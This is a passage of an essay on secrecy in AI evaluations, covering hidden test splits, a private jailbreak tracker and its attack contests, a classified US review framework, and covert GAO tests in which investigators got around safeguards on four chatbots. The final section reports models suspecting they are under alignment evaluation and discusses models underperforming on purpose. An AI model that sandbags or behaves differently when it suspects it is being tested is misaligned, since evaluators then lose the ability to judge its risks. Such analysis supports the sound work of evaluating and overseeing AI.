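However, publishing a test's design weakens the case for random testing, because it tells developers which abilities count. An evaluator could get some of the benefits of both by publishing a long list of possible subjects and testing a few at random each time. The list could include subjects the evaluator has no questions for yet, but developers would eventually notice that these never came up.

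Another option is to split the questions. On Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, contestants get feedback from a public part of the test during the contest, and a hidden part decides the final ranking. Comparing scores on the two parts can expose memorisation. If a model scores 80% on 300 public questions and 65% on 300 equally difficult private ones, the standard error of the gap is about 3.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 15. But if both parts cover the same subjects, the comparison can't reveal that the test leaves a subject out. It also can't detect training on the type of task being tested, which raises both scores. That may be one reason private test sets made no visible difference to saturation in the benchmarks Akhtar and colleagues studied.

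Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful behaviour, applies this approach to dangerous uses of AI in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It publishes results for each model but keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data. On its test of safeguards against biological misuse, a single attack succeeded 6.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Hidden questions suit this kind of test because developers want their safeguards to do well, and the best way to prepare for unknown attacks is to build safeguards that work broadly.

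Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests, which have produced 8.5 million conversations since September 2024 and paid out over $1 million in prizes. The contests are a practical way to keep a test changing, but they mostly find new ways to cause known kinds of harm, so the company still has to decide which other risks to test.

### The classified American process

The United States has gone much further with secrecy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable ones before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a classified threshold. The government can then ask for up to 30 days of access to such a model before its release.

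The framework was due by 1 August. Two days later the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that much of the rest of the industry did not know which models the framework covered or what the thresholds were.

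Attempts to learn more have mostly failed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government gave it 132 pages of records, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement to settle the request, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

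Neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, although OpenAI has said that it submitted Astra. The reviews seem to matter, since VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name the models, so outsiders can't judge whether those decisions were right.

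*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) notes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days while officials were still working on the framework. A company that could face such a shutdown has a strong reason to want a low score, and classified tasks at least make it harder to train a model to fail them.

But companies know that the classified benchmark concerns hacking, so keeping its contents secret gives them no new reason to prepare for tests of biology or manipulation. Some companies will probably also learn more about the benchmark than others. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, expects participating companies to learn how their own models score. If so, a large company that goes through several reviews will gradually work out what the government looks for, while a small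 competitor with its first powerful model will have to guess.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Hickok, though critical of the order, acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect. Publishing some tests of dangerous capabilities would also be directly harmful. A set of questions about making a pathogen would help an attacker if it included the answers, and publishing a hacking test built on undisclosed software flaws would reveal those flaws to everyone.

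On the other hand, secrecy makes a test's faults harder to find. Because OpenAI could read the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, it could show that about 30% of them were broken. If a classified hacking benchmark had as many faults, a dangerous model might score below the threshold, and nobody outside the government could find out why.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres have secure facilities and don't rely on money from AI companies. However, they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the companies.

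Independent assessors could report on a test's quality without publishing anything dangerous. If they checked 50 of 600 questions at random and found no faults, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 6% of the questions were faulty. They could also report whether an outside team got similar scores from the same model. These checks would catch broken questions but might miss a subject the test leaves out, so the assessors would also need to see the test's design.

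De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and keeping the test methods classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with public limits on things like encryption key length. Public thresholds would help smaller companies plan. However, a company can read a key length off its own product, but it has to test for hacking ability. A public threshold such as "can carry out an attack without human help" would mean little without some description of the test.

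Evaluators can also publish their findings but withhold the details. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators got around the safeguards on all four and obtained usable information for an attack in less than 12 hours each. GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which model received which scenario.

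The companies couldn't prepare for GAO's tests because they didn't know about them. But each model faced only one scenario, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the models. Outsiders can't repeat the work. The secrecy from developers was also temporary, because GAO later discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

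Secrecy is easier to accept from an organisation that publishes as much as it safely can, and the American government has become less open. Its civilian AI testing centre, CAISSI, worked with Scale AI to build DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. They kept the questions private but announced the results in October. The best models answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. By November, the centre had stopped publishing its own research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

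### Models that recognise tests

A model can suspect that it is being tested even when the test is kept secret from its developer. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations test how a model tends to behave, and a model that suspects a test may behave better. The figure doesn't show how often this suspicion changed the model's behavior, and it doesn't cover tests of dangerous capabilities.

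Whether a model recognises a capability test matters less when it scores high. If a model realises that a company network is simulated and breaks into it anyway, it has still shown that it can. A low score is harder to trust, because a model with a reason to underperform could do so even on questions that neither it nor its developer had seen.

New questions in a familiar format may not stop a model from recognising a test, since it could be reacting to the format. A new test design might look less like a test until later models learn to recognise it. Covert tests like GAO's probably look most like real use, because the investigators used the same products as everyone else. But those products have safeguards, and their users can't switch off refusals or retrain the model for the task. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous capability needs to do both, and a model without refusals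 that is given a series of dangerous tasks has good evidence that it is being tested.
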